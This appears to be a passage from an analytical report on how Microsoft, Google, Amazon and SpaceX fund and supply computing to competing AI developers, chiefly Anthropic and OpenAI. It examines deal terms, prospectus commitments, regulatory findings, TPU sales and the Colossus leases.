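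By then Microsoft also wanted other models. It had been training its own, which Holmes described in *Meet MAI-1* as large enough to compete with the best from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Nadella said on Microsoft's July 2026 earnings call that the company was designing its products so that "every model is substitutable". This is Spolsky's advice to commoditize your complements, applied to AI models, and it is nearly the reverse of Microsoft's strategy in 2019.

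### The November 2025 deal with Anthropic

Three weeks after the October restructuring, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to Nvidia. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure capacity, running on Nvidia's chips, and could contract for more, up to a total of one gigawatt. Microsoft would keep Claude available in Copilot and offer it to Azure customers, making it the only frontier model on all three of the largest clouds.

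Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* quoted Nadella as saying, "We're increasingly going to be customers of each other," and noted the circularity of such deals. If Microsoft and Nvidia invested the full $15 billion and Anthropic spent it all on Azure, they would have financed half of Anthropic's $30 billion commitment. Anthropic would still need to find the other $15 billion, so the arrangement also depended on real demand for Claude.

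Microsoft now owned shares in two competing developers and sold computing to both, but it did not give Anthropic the role that OpenAI had held. Amazon remained Anthropic's primary cloud and training partner, and Anthropic's $30 billion commitment to Azure was less than an eighth of what OpenAI had promised in October. In the quarter to June 2026, Microsoft recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment.

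Microsoft's own models may now matter more to OpenAI and Anthropic than which of the two it chooses. In October 2026, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told staff that the company had trained a better model than OpenAI's with a quarter of the computing power, according to Ehsan (2026, *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s*). As of July, customers still wanted more Azure capacity than Microsoft could supply. If Microsoft still follows the order Hood described in January, its own researchers get new GPUs before Azure customers do, and OpenAI and Anthropic must rely on their contracts and on the other clouds they are now free to use.

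## Google and Amazon as funders and suppliers of their competitors

Among the frontier developers, Anthropic depends most on suppliers that compete with it. Google trains Gemini, one of the main alternatives to Anthropic's Claude, and Amazon trains the less prominent Nova models. Both have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and filled data centres with chips for it. They gain when Claude sells well, because Anthropic pays them for computing and they own part of the company, but they lose when Claude takes customers from their own models. They might accept that loss because they want the cloud revenue, a hedge against their own models falling behind, or a demanding customer for the chips they design.

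### The deals with Anthropic

Google invested in Anthropic before Amazon did, putting in $550 million in early 2023. In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, counted about $2.55 billion from Google and $8 billion from Amazon in the early deals. In return, Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud and $4 billion on Amazon's. Later deals were many times larger.

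| Date | Supplier | Investment | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | Google | $550 million | Google becomes Anthropic's preferred cloud |
| September 2023 | Amazon | Up to $4 billion | $4 billion of spending on Amazon's cloud over five years |
| October 2023 | Google | Up to $2 billion | At least $3 billion of spending on Google's cloud |
| November 2024 | Amazon | Another $4 billion | Amazon becomes the main training partner |
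| October 2025 | Google | None announced | Up to 1 million TPUs, more than 1 gigawatt |
| April 6, 2026 | Google and Broadcom | None announced | Several gigawatts of TPUs from 2027 |
| April 20, 2026 | Amazon | $5 billion, and up to $20 billion more | Up to 5 gigawatts, for more than $100 billion over ten years |
| Late April 2026 | Google | $10 billion, and up to $30 billion more | 5 gigawatts |

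Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* put the October 2025 deal at up to a million chips and more than a gigawatt, or about a kilowatt for each chip and its share of the cooling and networking. At that ratio, 5 gigawatts would run about 5 million chips, or fewer if newer chips use more power.

Anthropic (2026) called the April 6 agreement its largest computing commitment to date, but still described Amazon as its primary cloud provider and training partner. Amazon had already built Anthropic a cluster, Project Rainier, which opened in October 2025 with nearly half a million Trainium chips. The investment site inter.capital put the April 6 agreement's new TPU capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts. That capacity may overlap with the 5 gigawatts Google promised later in April, because Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* described the second deal as an expansion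 of the first.

That same month, OpenAI had told its shareholders it expected to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, far more than Anthropic. Google and Amazon were therefore adding capacity for the developer with less of it, which tends to narrow the gap in computing power.

Google bought its $10 billion of Anthropic shares at a valuation of $350 billion. Investors had agreed on that pre-money valuation in February, when Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By early April revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, and Fortune (2026) put the valuation at $965 billion in June, which would have made Google's new shares worth about $27 billion, ignoring dilution. Anthropic may therefore have paid for some of its capacity with cheap shares, which makes its computing costs hard to compare with those of other developers.

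### How an investment comes back

Amazon's April 2026 deal shows how invested money returns as cloud spending:

1. Amazon pays Anthropic $5 billion and receives shares.
2. Anthropic must pay Amazon at least $110 billion for computing between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year.
3. At that average rate, Amazon gets its $5 billion back in less than six months and still owns the shares.
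4. Amazon offers further money in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity, so more investment comes with more capacity to pay for.

If Amazon eventually invests the full $25 billion it announced, that will cover 23% of what Anthropic must pay Amazon. In 2023, Amazon promised to invest up to $4 billion and Anthropic promised to spend $4 billion, so Amazon could have financed the entire commitment. The newer deal is less circular because most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

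The cost of the shares to Amazon depends on whether it has spare capacity. Suppose Amazon spends 65 cents to provide a dollar of computing. If Anthropic spends the $5 billion on capacity that Amazon could not otherwise have sold, Amazon gets $5 billion of shares for $3.25 billion. During a shortage, another customer would have bought that capacity, so the shares cost Amazon the full $5 billion. Investing in a customer is therefore cheaper for a cloud company with idle chips than for one that has sold out.

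Amazon can also recover money by paying Anthropic less. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) found that Amazon still holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic that it has not converted into shares, because doing so would take its ownership above a 12% limit. When the loans fall due, Amazon can deduct them from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

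Google attached different conditions. Anthropic can ask Google for more money until December 2030, but has to meet revenue targets and conditions in its computing agreements with other companies. Google can delay the money if Anthropic misses the revenue targets. According to Zinner, Google was still offering up to $20 billion in October, less than the $30 billion announced in April, and Amazon was offering up to $15 billion, less than the $20 billion announced in April.

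Broadcom, Google's partner on TPUs, leases TPU systems to Anthropic and offers up to $42 billion in financing for the lease payments. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the interest compounds instead of falling due in cash. At 9%, a dollar of rent deferred for five years would grow to about $1.54. The financing lets Anthropic take delivery of chips before it has the revenue to pay for them, but it makes the chips more expensive than they would be for a developer with plenty of cash.

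### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended figures for the three clouds. The Broadcom figure appeared earlier, in a confidential draft that Reuters described in a story KSL published as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

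| Supplier | Commitment | Period | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract and does not fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft does the same, or for any block of capacity it has not delivered |
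| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | Only if one side defaults |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | With 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Google and others, for later TPUs | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | The amount depends on delivery, price and other conditions |

Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies' minimums even if it does not use the capacity. But the companies must deliver that capacity, and as Sean points out, they earn the money only as they hand it over in working order. A supplier that slows delivery to help its own models therefore delays its own revenue.

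Press accounts gave very different totals for Anthropic's commitments because they counted different things:

- The range of $542 billion to $567 billion comes from Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. It combines $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 and 2027 with the estimate for later TPUs.
- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, or as much as $750 billion once chip leases were included. The first figure includes the full $120.5 billion for SpaceX, though Anthropic can cancel most of it.
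- The amended total of $895.4 billion covers purchases, services and leases through 2045, including leases on sites that have not yet opened. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), it leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion with no fixed price.

Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion falls under contracts that a party can end or that depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. Without those contracts, the total is about $682 billion. Adding the unpriced agreements to the full $895.4 billion could bring it to $1.07 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that a second amendment on November 10 raised the main figure to $900.9 billion.

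Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained at a conference in December 2025 why the company takes on such obligations. He said Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring in. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. He said the company plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the tenth percentile of its expected growth.

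### The warnings in the prospectus

Anthropic told investors that its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft was "multifaceted and complex." All three are its suppliers, shareholders, customers and competitors. Anthropic warned that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" and may "gain insight" into its business and computing requirements that could help them compete against it. Reuters also quoted a warning that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with Anthropic's.

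Such warnings describe two dangers. A supplier can leave Anthropic short of chips by putting its own needs first. It can also use what it learns about how much computing Anthropic has ordered, and for when, to plan its own models and prices, even if it delivers every chip on time. Lawyers write these warnings to protect a company from lawsuits and include harms that may never happen, so the warnings are not evidence that any supplier has mistreated Anthropic.

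Anthropic protects itself mainly by using several suppliers. According to Forlini, it spent years building software that assigns each job to a suitable chip, choosing among Trainium, TPUs, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes thought this gave Anthropic more room for error than a smaller lab would have. Rolfes also distinguished between capacity under contract and capacity that has permits and power. Having several suppliers helps less if they all run late at once.

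Anthropic has also begun leasing chips and data centres more directly, under a plan called Anthropic Direct. Other companies find the land and power and manage the buildings. This gives Anthropic more control over its capacity and makes it less dependent on Google's cloud, but it still relies on Google because many of the chips are TPUs.

### What the FTC and the British authority found

The FTC's staff studied these relationships before the largest deals. In January 2024 the commission ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The companies supplied documents through September. To protect the companies' secrets, the staff did not reveal which company had written what, and often said only that something was true of "at least one" partnership.

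The staff found that the cloud companies had rights to a share of their partners' profits or revenue and, in some cases, to exclusive treatment or consultation. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before offering it on its partner's cloud, or give its direct customers a substantially better version.

The cloud companies also learned a great deal from their partners. One wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Another planned to train its own models on the outputs of its partner's models. One document described partnerships as a "bridge" until the cloud company's own model was competitive. At least one cloud company received data on its partner's customers and revenue. At least one of the three partnerships had therefore already given a cloud company the kind of insight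 Anthropic warned about, though it may not have been one of Anthropic's.

The documents show less about who got chips. Some developers received discounts significantly larger than some advertised discounts, but the staff did not compare them with what other large customers negotiated privately. One cloud company complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs and "driving hoarding behavior". A cloud company, possibly the same one, wrote in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. These documents suggest that a partnership can help the partner catch up with larger rivals while making it harder for developers outside it to catch up.

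In the fifth part of their study, the staff suggested that a cloud company might limit computing for developers other than its partner, and that exclusive terms could make it hard for a partner to leave. They did not find that either practice had broken the law, or measure any effect on competition. Ferguson voted to publish the study but objected to this part in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Melissa Holyoak, another Republican commissioner, joined. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, and told readers to skip the fifth part or read it "with tremendous skepticism."

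Ferguson's complaint is fair for the predictions, since the staff had no information from developers outside the partnerships, the ones who would have been refused. It does not weaken the findings about contracts and information, which came from the companies' own documents. But those findings describe contracts from before October 2025, when Anthropic's purchases from Google became much larger, and the companies may have changed their terms since.

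Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked at the same three partnerships, but asked whether each one counted as a merger:

- In September 2024 it closed its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic's British sales were no more than £70 million, and the two companies did not together supply a quarter of any relevant market, so the deal was too small for the authority to review.
- In November 2024 it decided that Google had not gained "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that can make a deal a merger in British law.
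- In March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not moved up to controlling it, so there was no new merger to review.

None of these decisions means that the partnerships are harmless to competition. A cloud company can favor its own lab, or a lab it has invested in, without controlling the customer that loses out. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold a class of shares that normally carries no votes. Google and Amazon can still put pressure on Anthropic through the capacity they supply and the financing they can withhold.

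### How the TPU became a product

Google began using TPUs in its own data centres in 2015, announced them in 2016 and started renting them to cloud customers in 2018. For years, developers could use TPUs only in Google's cloud. Anthropic was the most important outside customer, and Google owned a stake in it.

OpenAI, in which Google is not known to own any shares, started renting TPUs in 2025 but soon said that it had no plans to use them on a large scale. Before that statement, according to *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026), Nvidia "sprang into action" and made a new deal with OpenAI. OpenAI may have gained from its TPU trial mainly by showing Nvidia that it had another choice.

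In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google's AI Chips* reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs, citing one person familiar with the matter. The price and number of chips are unknown. OpenAI had also advertised for an engineer to adapt its best models to TPUs, for both training and serving customers. Moving a model to a different kind of chip takes a good deal of engineering, so the job advertisement suggests that the plan is more than a bargaining tactic.

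On the day of that report, Oracle announced it would offer Google's eighth-generation TPUs in its cloud from 2027, the first major cloud outside Google to do so. Parekh, drawing on The Information, wrote that Oracle is buying the chips and will offer them to large customers it shares with Google. OpenAI could be one of these customers, since Oracle is one of its main cloud suppliers, but neither company has confirmed this.

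In November 2025, press reports said Meta was in talks to rent Google's TPUs in 2026 and install them in its own data centres from 2027. By October 2026, Parekh listed Meta among the TPU's customers. Alphabet said that month that sales of TPU systems had contributed meaningfully to Google Cloud's growth, but gave no figure. Google Cloud's revenue in the quarter was $30.7 billion, about twice that of a year earlier, and its operating profit was $11.1 billion.

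Anthropic is still by far the largest known outside buyer of Google's TPUs. Parekh estimated that its TPU commitments total roughly $400 billion, about half of all its commitments by his count. His total combines $161.2 billion of Broadcom leases, the $114.5 billion that Anthropic then owed Google Cloud, and the estimate for later TPUs. The true share may be lower, because the total includes all of the Google Cloud spending and Anthropic did not disclose how much of that is for TPUs.

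### Who gets the newest TPUs

When OpenAI began renting TPUs in 2025, an anonymous Google Cloud employee told The Information that Google was not offering it the most powerful ones. The claim rests on this single account. OpenAI was also only a small TPU customer then, so Google may have been saving its newest chips for larger orders rather than keeping them from a competitor.

Google treated Anthropic better than OpenAI. In December 2025, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, disclosed that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of systems built around Ironwood, the seventh-generation TPU and the newest on sale at the time. Google owned shares in Anthropic and had no known stake in OpenAI, so the difference is consistent with the favoritism economists would predict. Anthropic had also committed to buying far more, however, and a seller with no stake in either company might have made the same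 choice.

Google's own lab has had a head start on at least one generation of the company's chips. In December 2024, Google opened its sixth-generation chip, Trillium, to all cloud customers in the same week that it released the first Gemini 2.0 model, which it had already trained on Trillium. Some head start is unavoidable, because a chip's designer has to test it before anyone else can rely on it.

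Google's head start over large customers in using its own chips may be shrinking. Oracle's offer includes both versions of the eighth generation of these chips, one for training models and one for running them. However, Google introduced that generation in April 2026, so Oracle's customers will begin using it at least eight months later, and Google may be testing the next one by then.

Google does not publish how many TPUs go to its own lab, Google DeepMind, and how many go to outside customers. Anthropic's direct leases with Broadcom give it some protection, because neither side can cancel them unless the other defaults. In a shortage, Google might delay new capacity in its own cloud, but it could not take back the leased chips. It could still decide who gets the next chip design first.

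Google's stake in Anthropic also gives Google a reason not to withhold chips from it. Court documents put the stake at 14% in early 2025, and Zinner found that the companies' agreements cap it at 14.99%, though Google can waive the cap. If Google held back $10 billion of capacity and the shortage lowered Anthropic's value by $50 billion, a 14% stake would lose $7 billion. Google Cloud would also lose about $3.6 billion in profit at its recent margin of 36%, unless it could rent the chips to someone else. Google would have to gain between $7 billion and $10.6 billion from its own models to make this worthwhile. It might gain that much if the chips gave Gemini a large lead, so the stake discourages Google from favoring its own lab but doesn't rule it out.

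### Amazon's bets on Anthropic and OpenAI

In February 2026, Amazon offered OpenAI $50 billion. It planned to pay $15 billion at first and the rest once OpenAI met certain conditions. OpenAI in turn agreed to spend $100 billion over eight years on Amazon's cloud, on top of the $38 billion it had already committed, and to use 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity. Two months later, Amazon made its new offer to Anthropic.

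Amazon has offered more money to OpenAI than to Anthropic, its older partner. If it invests the full amounts, it will have put $50 billion into OpenAI and $33 billion into Anthropic. But it has promised Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of computing capacity, more than twice the Trainium capacity that OpenAI promised to use.

Amazon's shares give it a slight reason to favor Anthropic. Amazon owns roughly 12% of Anthropic because of the 12% limit, while $50 billion would buy it about 6% of OpenAI at the price of the February deal. Suppose Amazon has one batch of scarce chips that both developers would buy at the same price. If the batch would add $10 billion to either company's value, Amazon's shares gain $1.2 billion when Anthropic gets it and $600 million when OpenAI does. Amazon would gain more by supplying OpenAI only if OpenAI could create more than twice as much value with the chips.

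Like Hanson's firms that own shares in each other, a supplier with stakes in two competitors may tolerate a wide gap between them. Amazon profits from the total value of OpenAI and Anthropic and has no particular reason to want them equally matched. It would lose if one damaged the other by cutting prices, but it could gain if one pulled ahead, provided the leader kept buying computing from Amazon.

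Amazon also has reason to avoid offending either Anthropic or OpenAI. By Sean's figures, Anthropic's $110 billion equals about 19% of the orders that Amazon's cloud had yet to fill at the end of September 2026. OpenAI's $138 billion would be up to another 24%, depending on how much OpenAI had already spent. Amazon could put some of this revenue at risk if either company suspected that the other was getting chips first.

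### Why they supply a competitor

Cloud revenue is the simplest motive. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google's cloud average about $16.5 billion a year, or 13% of Google Cloud's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the quarter to September 2026, so when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude, Google may get some of the money back, though Anthropic also buys from several other suppliers. If Google refused to supply Anthropic, it would lose both that customer and Anthropic's payments for computing.

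The FTC's staff found the same motive in the companies' own documents. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. According to another document, the risk was small because the company could resell the equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money. This reasoning works well for ordinary GPUs in a shortage, but less well if demand for AI falls everywhere at once.

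Hedging explains Google's stake in Anthropic better than it explains why Google supplies Anthropic with computing. If Claude took $100 billion of value from Google's AI business and all of it went to Anthropic, a 14% stake would return only $14 billion, so Google would still much rather win with Gemini. The ownership limits keep the hedge small, but it has still been very profitable. At the June valuation of $965 billion, 14% of Anthropic was worth about $135 billion. Few investors expected such a gain in 2023, so it is weak evidence of why Google first invested.

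A large outside customer also helps a cloud company cover the cost of designing a chip, which is roughly the same whether the company makes one million or three million. A frontier developer also finds faults that smaller customers would not. One participant in the FTC's study estimated that designing chips with a developer had given the cloud company better performance for the money. At least one cloud company wanted to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

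This motive is probably stronger for Amazon than for Google. Google can prove that TPUs work at the frontier by training Gemini on them, whereas Amazon has no comparable model of its own and needs Anthropic or OpenAI to show other buyers what Trainium can do. That would explain why Amazon releases money to Anthropic as capacity milestones are reached and why it wanted OpenAI to commit to using Trainium. An investor that only wanted a hedge would not need either condition.

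Google's reasons for supplying competitors are clearer from its newer sales than from its investments. OpenAI, Meta and Oracle's customers can all use TPUs to compete with Gemini, and Google is not known to own a stake in OpenAI or to have asked for one. Google must expect to earn enough from selling chips and computing to justify helping these competitors. It is also taking customers from Nvidia.

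Google and Amazon could become less willing to fund and supply their competitors if capacity stayed scarce and their own models became more valuable. Google would face this conflict first, since Gemini uses the same TPUs that Anthropic rents and OpenAI wants to buy. Alphabet already plans to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026 and has spent more cash than it brought in. It can ease the conflict by adding capacity, but only as fast as TSMC and the memory makers can supply it.

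## xAI's entry with bought chips and SpaceX's leases to rival developers

Google and Amazon spent years designing chips before they had any to rent to other developers. Elon Musk's xAI instead trained its Grok models on standard Nvidia systems. It started in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, with no chips, data centre or model, and in less than two years a Grok model took first place in a major ranking. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought xAI and began renting its data centres to competing developers, on terms that let SpaceX take the chips back.

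### Buying a place at the frontier

xAI began as a tenant. It trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s at Oracle, which would cost about $350 million a year at $2 an hour each, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Musk wanted a much larger cluster, and wanted it quickly, so xAI built its own in a disused factory in Memphis, Tennessee, and called it Colossus. The first 100,000 GPUs were running in September 2024, and roughly another 100,000 by February 2025. The first phase took 122 days according to Galileo Research (2026), an anonymous website that repeats a figure Musk announced at the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the leading data centres of mid-2024 at the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, so xAI had matched the largest sites in the world eighteen months after it started.

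xAI's models improved about as quickly. Chatbot Arena and an index that combines several tests, published by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, give a rough idea of how the models rank.

| Model | Release | Standing at release |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 1 | November 2023 | Ahead of GPT-3.5 but behind GPT-4 in xAI's own tests |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | Close to the leaders on Chatbot Arena |
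| Grok 3 | February 2025 | First on Chatbot Arena |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | First on the Artificial Analysis index, with 73 points against 70 for the best OpenAI and Google models |
| Grok 4.1 | November 2025 | First on Chatbot Arena, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro a day later |

xAI never stayed in front for long. OpenAI released GPT-5 four weeks after Grok 4 and moved slightly ahead. Two months before Grok 3 came out, OpenAI had also announced better results on several tests for o3, a model it had not yet released. But xAI was clearly within months of the leaders, and it had got there without a chip of its own.

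Besides chips, xAI needed a great deal of money. It spent about $6 billion in capital on Colossus in 2024 and raised $12 billion from investors that year. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Much of that revenue came from the social network X, which xAI had absorbed.

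Power was harder to buy quickly. xAI brought in gas turbines that at first ran without Clean Air Act permits or pollution controls (Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). It got away with this by classifying the turbines as "temporary". A developer that waited for permits would have taken longer than 122 days.

xAI also hired people who already knew how to train large models. Musk's eleven co-founders came from places such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and the University of Toronto. Some of xAI's speed therefore came from what its competitors had learned, and common suppliers of chips cannot take the credit for that.

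xAI's rise is good evidence that a newcomer could buy its way to the frontier in 2024, provided it had billions of dollars and experienced researchers. It is weaker evidence that buying the same chips keeps a developer there. Epoch AI compares developers in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed as all their chips together. By its central estimates, xAI had 203,000 at the end of 2024 and Anthropic had 209,000. In May 2026, an analyst quoted by Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, estimated that Grok was earning less than $1 billion a year, while Anthropic was on track for more than $40 billion.

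Anthropic was two years older than xAI and added chips faster during 2025, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, xAI at one point had as much computing power as Anthropic, but later had far fewer paying customers. Its model development also slowed. Musk had promised Grok 5 by the end of 2025, but it was still in training the following May, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by Willison (2026). Musk's eleven co-founders had all left by then.

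### Why SpaceX had chips to spare

SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. On May 6, Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at Colossus 1, the original Memphis site, which had over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power. SpaceX published the price two weeks later and made similar deals with two other developers.

| Tenant | Start | Monthly rent | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
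| Anthropic | May 2026 | $1.25 billion, after a cheaper start | All of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, about 325,000 GPUs |
| Reflection AI | July 2026 | $150 million | Part of Colossus 2 |
| Google | October 2026 | A reported $920 million | 110,000 GPUs |

Reflection is a start-up that aims to build frontier models and publish their weights. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, put Reflection's lease from SpaceX at $6.3 billion through 2029 and noted that Nvidia was on both sides of the trade, as an investor in Reflection and the designer of the GPUs that Reflection is renting.

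Google's rent may be about 40% higher than Anthropic's original rent for the same computing power, perhaps because newer chips are cheaper to run and command higher rents. Google's rent works out to about $3,300 a month for each H100-equivalent. Anthropic's original rent works out to about $2,300 if all its GPUs at Colossus 2 were GB200s, a newer type than the H100.

SpaceX had capacity to spare partly because few people were using Grok. In *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, Axios quotes PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes as saying that Colossus 1 had capacity that "Grok's user base never grew into". The article also cites a report by The Information that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential. That figure could reflect inefficient software as well as idle machines.

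*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX also ran into delays on the connections between Colossus 1 and its other data centres, and into mismatches between their chips. These problems are serious for a developer that spreads one training run across several sites, but matter much less to a tenant that uses Colossus 1 on its own to answer customers' requests. Anthropic planned to use the capacity mainly for that purpose, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

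xAI had already moved its training to Colossus 2, a newer and larger site nearby. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and a large tenant turned idle equipment into revenue just before it did. Musk was also suing OpenAI, Anthropic's biggest competitor. Anthropic, for its part, badly needed chips. Dario Amodei said it had planned for tenfold growth and was growing at a rate of 80 times a year in early 2026.

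Refusing to lease to Anthropic would have cost SpaceX $15 billion a year in rent, at least fifteen times what Grok was earning. To make up for that, Grok would have had to win an implausible number of customers because Anthropic was short of computing capacity. A supplier whose own model sells poorly has little to protect by withholding capacity from rivals, so SpaceX had less reason to do so than Google, whose Gemini is a much stronger competitor to Claude.

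Musk at first said that SpaceX would keep Colossus 2 for Grok and its other products. The Reflection lease departed from that plan because it drew entirely on Colossus 2, as Curry (2026) noted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Turns to Reflection AI in $6.3B Compute Deal*.

The Anthropic lease moved computing power from xAI to a developer that already had more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) ranked xAI fifth among frontier developers at the end of 2025 and Anthropic third, behind OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Colossus 1 provides about 280,000 H100-equivalents, half of the estimated gap between Anthropic and OpenAI at that date. The lease therefore helped Anthropic keep up with OpenAI, but it left xAI with fewer chips to catch up with either company.

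### How SpaceX can take the chips back

The terms SpaceX first published ran through May 2029 and let either party leave on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) totaled the payments over three years. A week later, Musk described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice on either side. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the chips back "if compute gets super tight".

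According to SpaceX's final prospectus in June, either party could give 90 days' notice to end the lease after the first three months. This largely reconciles the two descriptions. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk was giving the shortest time the lease could last, and Bloomberg was giving its value if neither party ended it early. Anthropic was certain of less than $7.5 billion worth of computing, a sixth of the headline figure.

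The day after the deal became public, Musk wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if a tenant's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg noted that this condition was missing from the press release and might not be in the contract. Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called the condition a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

A right to reclaim chips for harm is less important than it sounds, because the agreements also have an ordinary 90-day notice clause. SpaceX told American securities regulators in June that either side could end the agreements "without adverse contractual consequences", so after the initial period Musk would not have to accuse Anthropic of anything. The right would give him more power only if it let him act during the initial period or in less than 90 days.

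Anthropic and SpaceX have since expanded the leases several times:

| Source of the terms | Most that Anthropic could pay | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's final prospectus, June 2026 | About $45 billion | After three months, around August 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft prospectus, reported in September | $84.5 billion | Not reported |
| Anthropic's prospectus, October | $120.5 billion | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

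The September figure comes from Reuters, as cited in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors compares the June and October terms in *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, two and a half times the June rate, once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity in December.

The larger agreements barely changed the notice clause. Anthropic would pay the full $120.5 billion only if both agreements ran their full term into 2029. If either side gave notice at the first opportunity, both agreements would end no later than June 2027. Seven months from December at the full rate come to $21.7 billion, so at least four-fifths of the total depends on neither company ending the agreements early. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon are much firmer.

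Using its right to leave would be expensive for SpaceX. Anthropic supplied 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, more than the US government did, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic's share would rise to about half if SpaceX's other revenue stayed the same. In June SpaceX told the regulators that it could easily find other customers for the chips because computing capacity was scarce. Finding them would have been harder in late November, when rental prices were falling.

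Anthropic may be the one to end its SpaceX leases. It reported in its amended prospectus that short-term computing cost significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, expected the SpaceX leases to be the first Anthropic dropped and warned that either side could end them before much of the replacement capacity arrived.

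Musk has some record of supplying competitors fairly. When he announced the deal, he compared it to SpaceX's rocket business, which launches satellites for companies that compete with its own Starlink network. But he had called Anthropic "evil" only three months earlier. The investor Gene Munster told Roytburg there was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years, and that his doubts were more about Musk than the contract.

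### What Anthropic would lose

The original 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 become a smaller share of Anthropic's capacity as the rest grows. In a memo to investors described by Quartz (2026), OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and forecast 7 to 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

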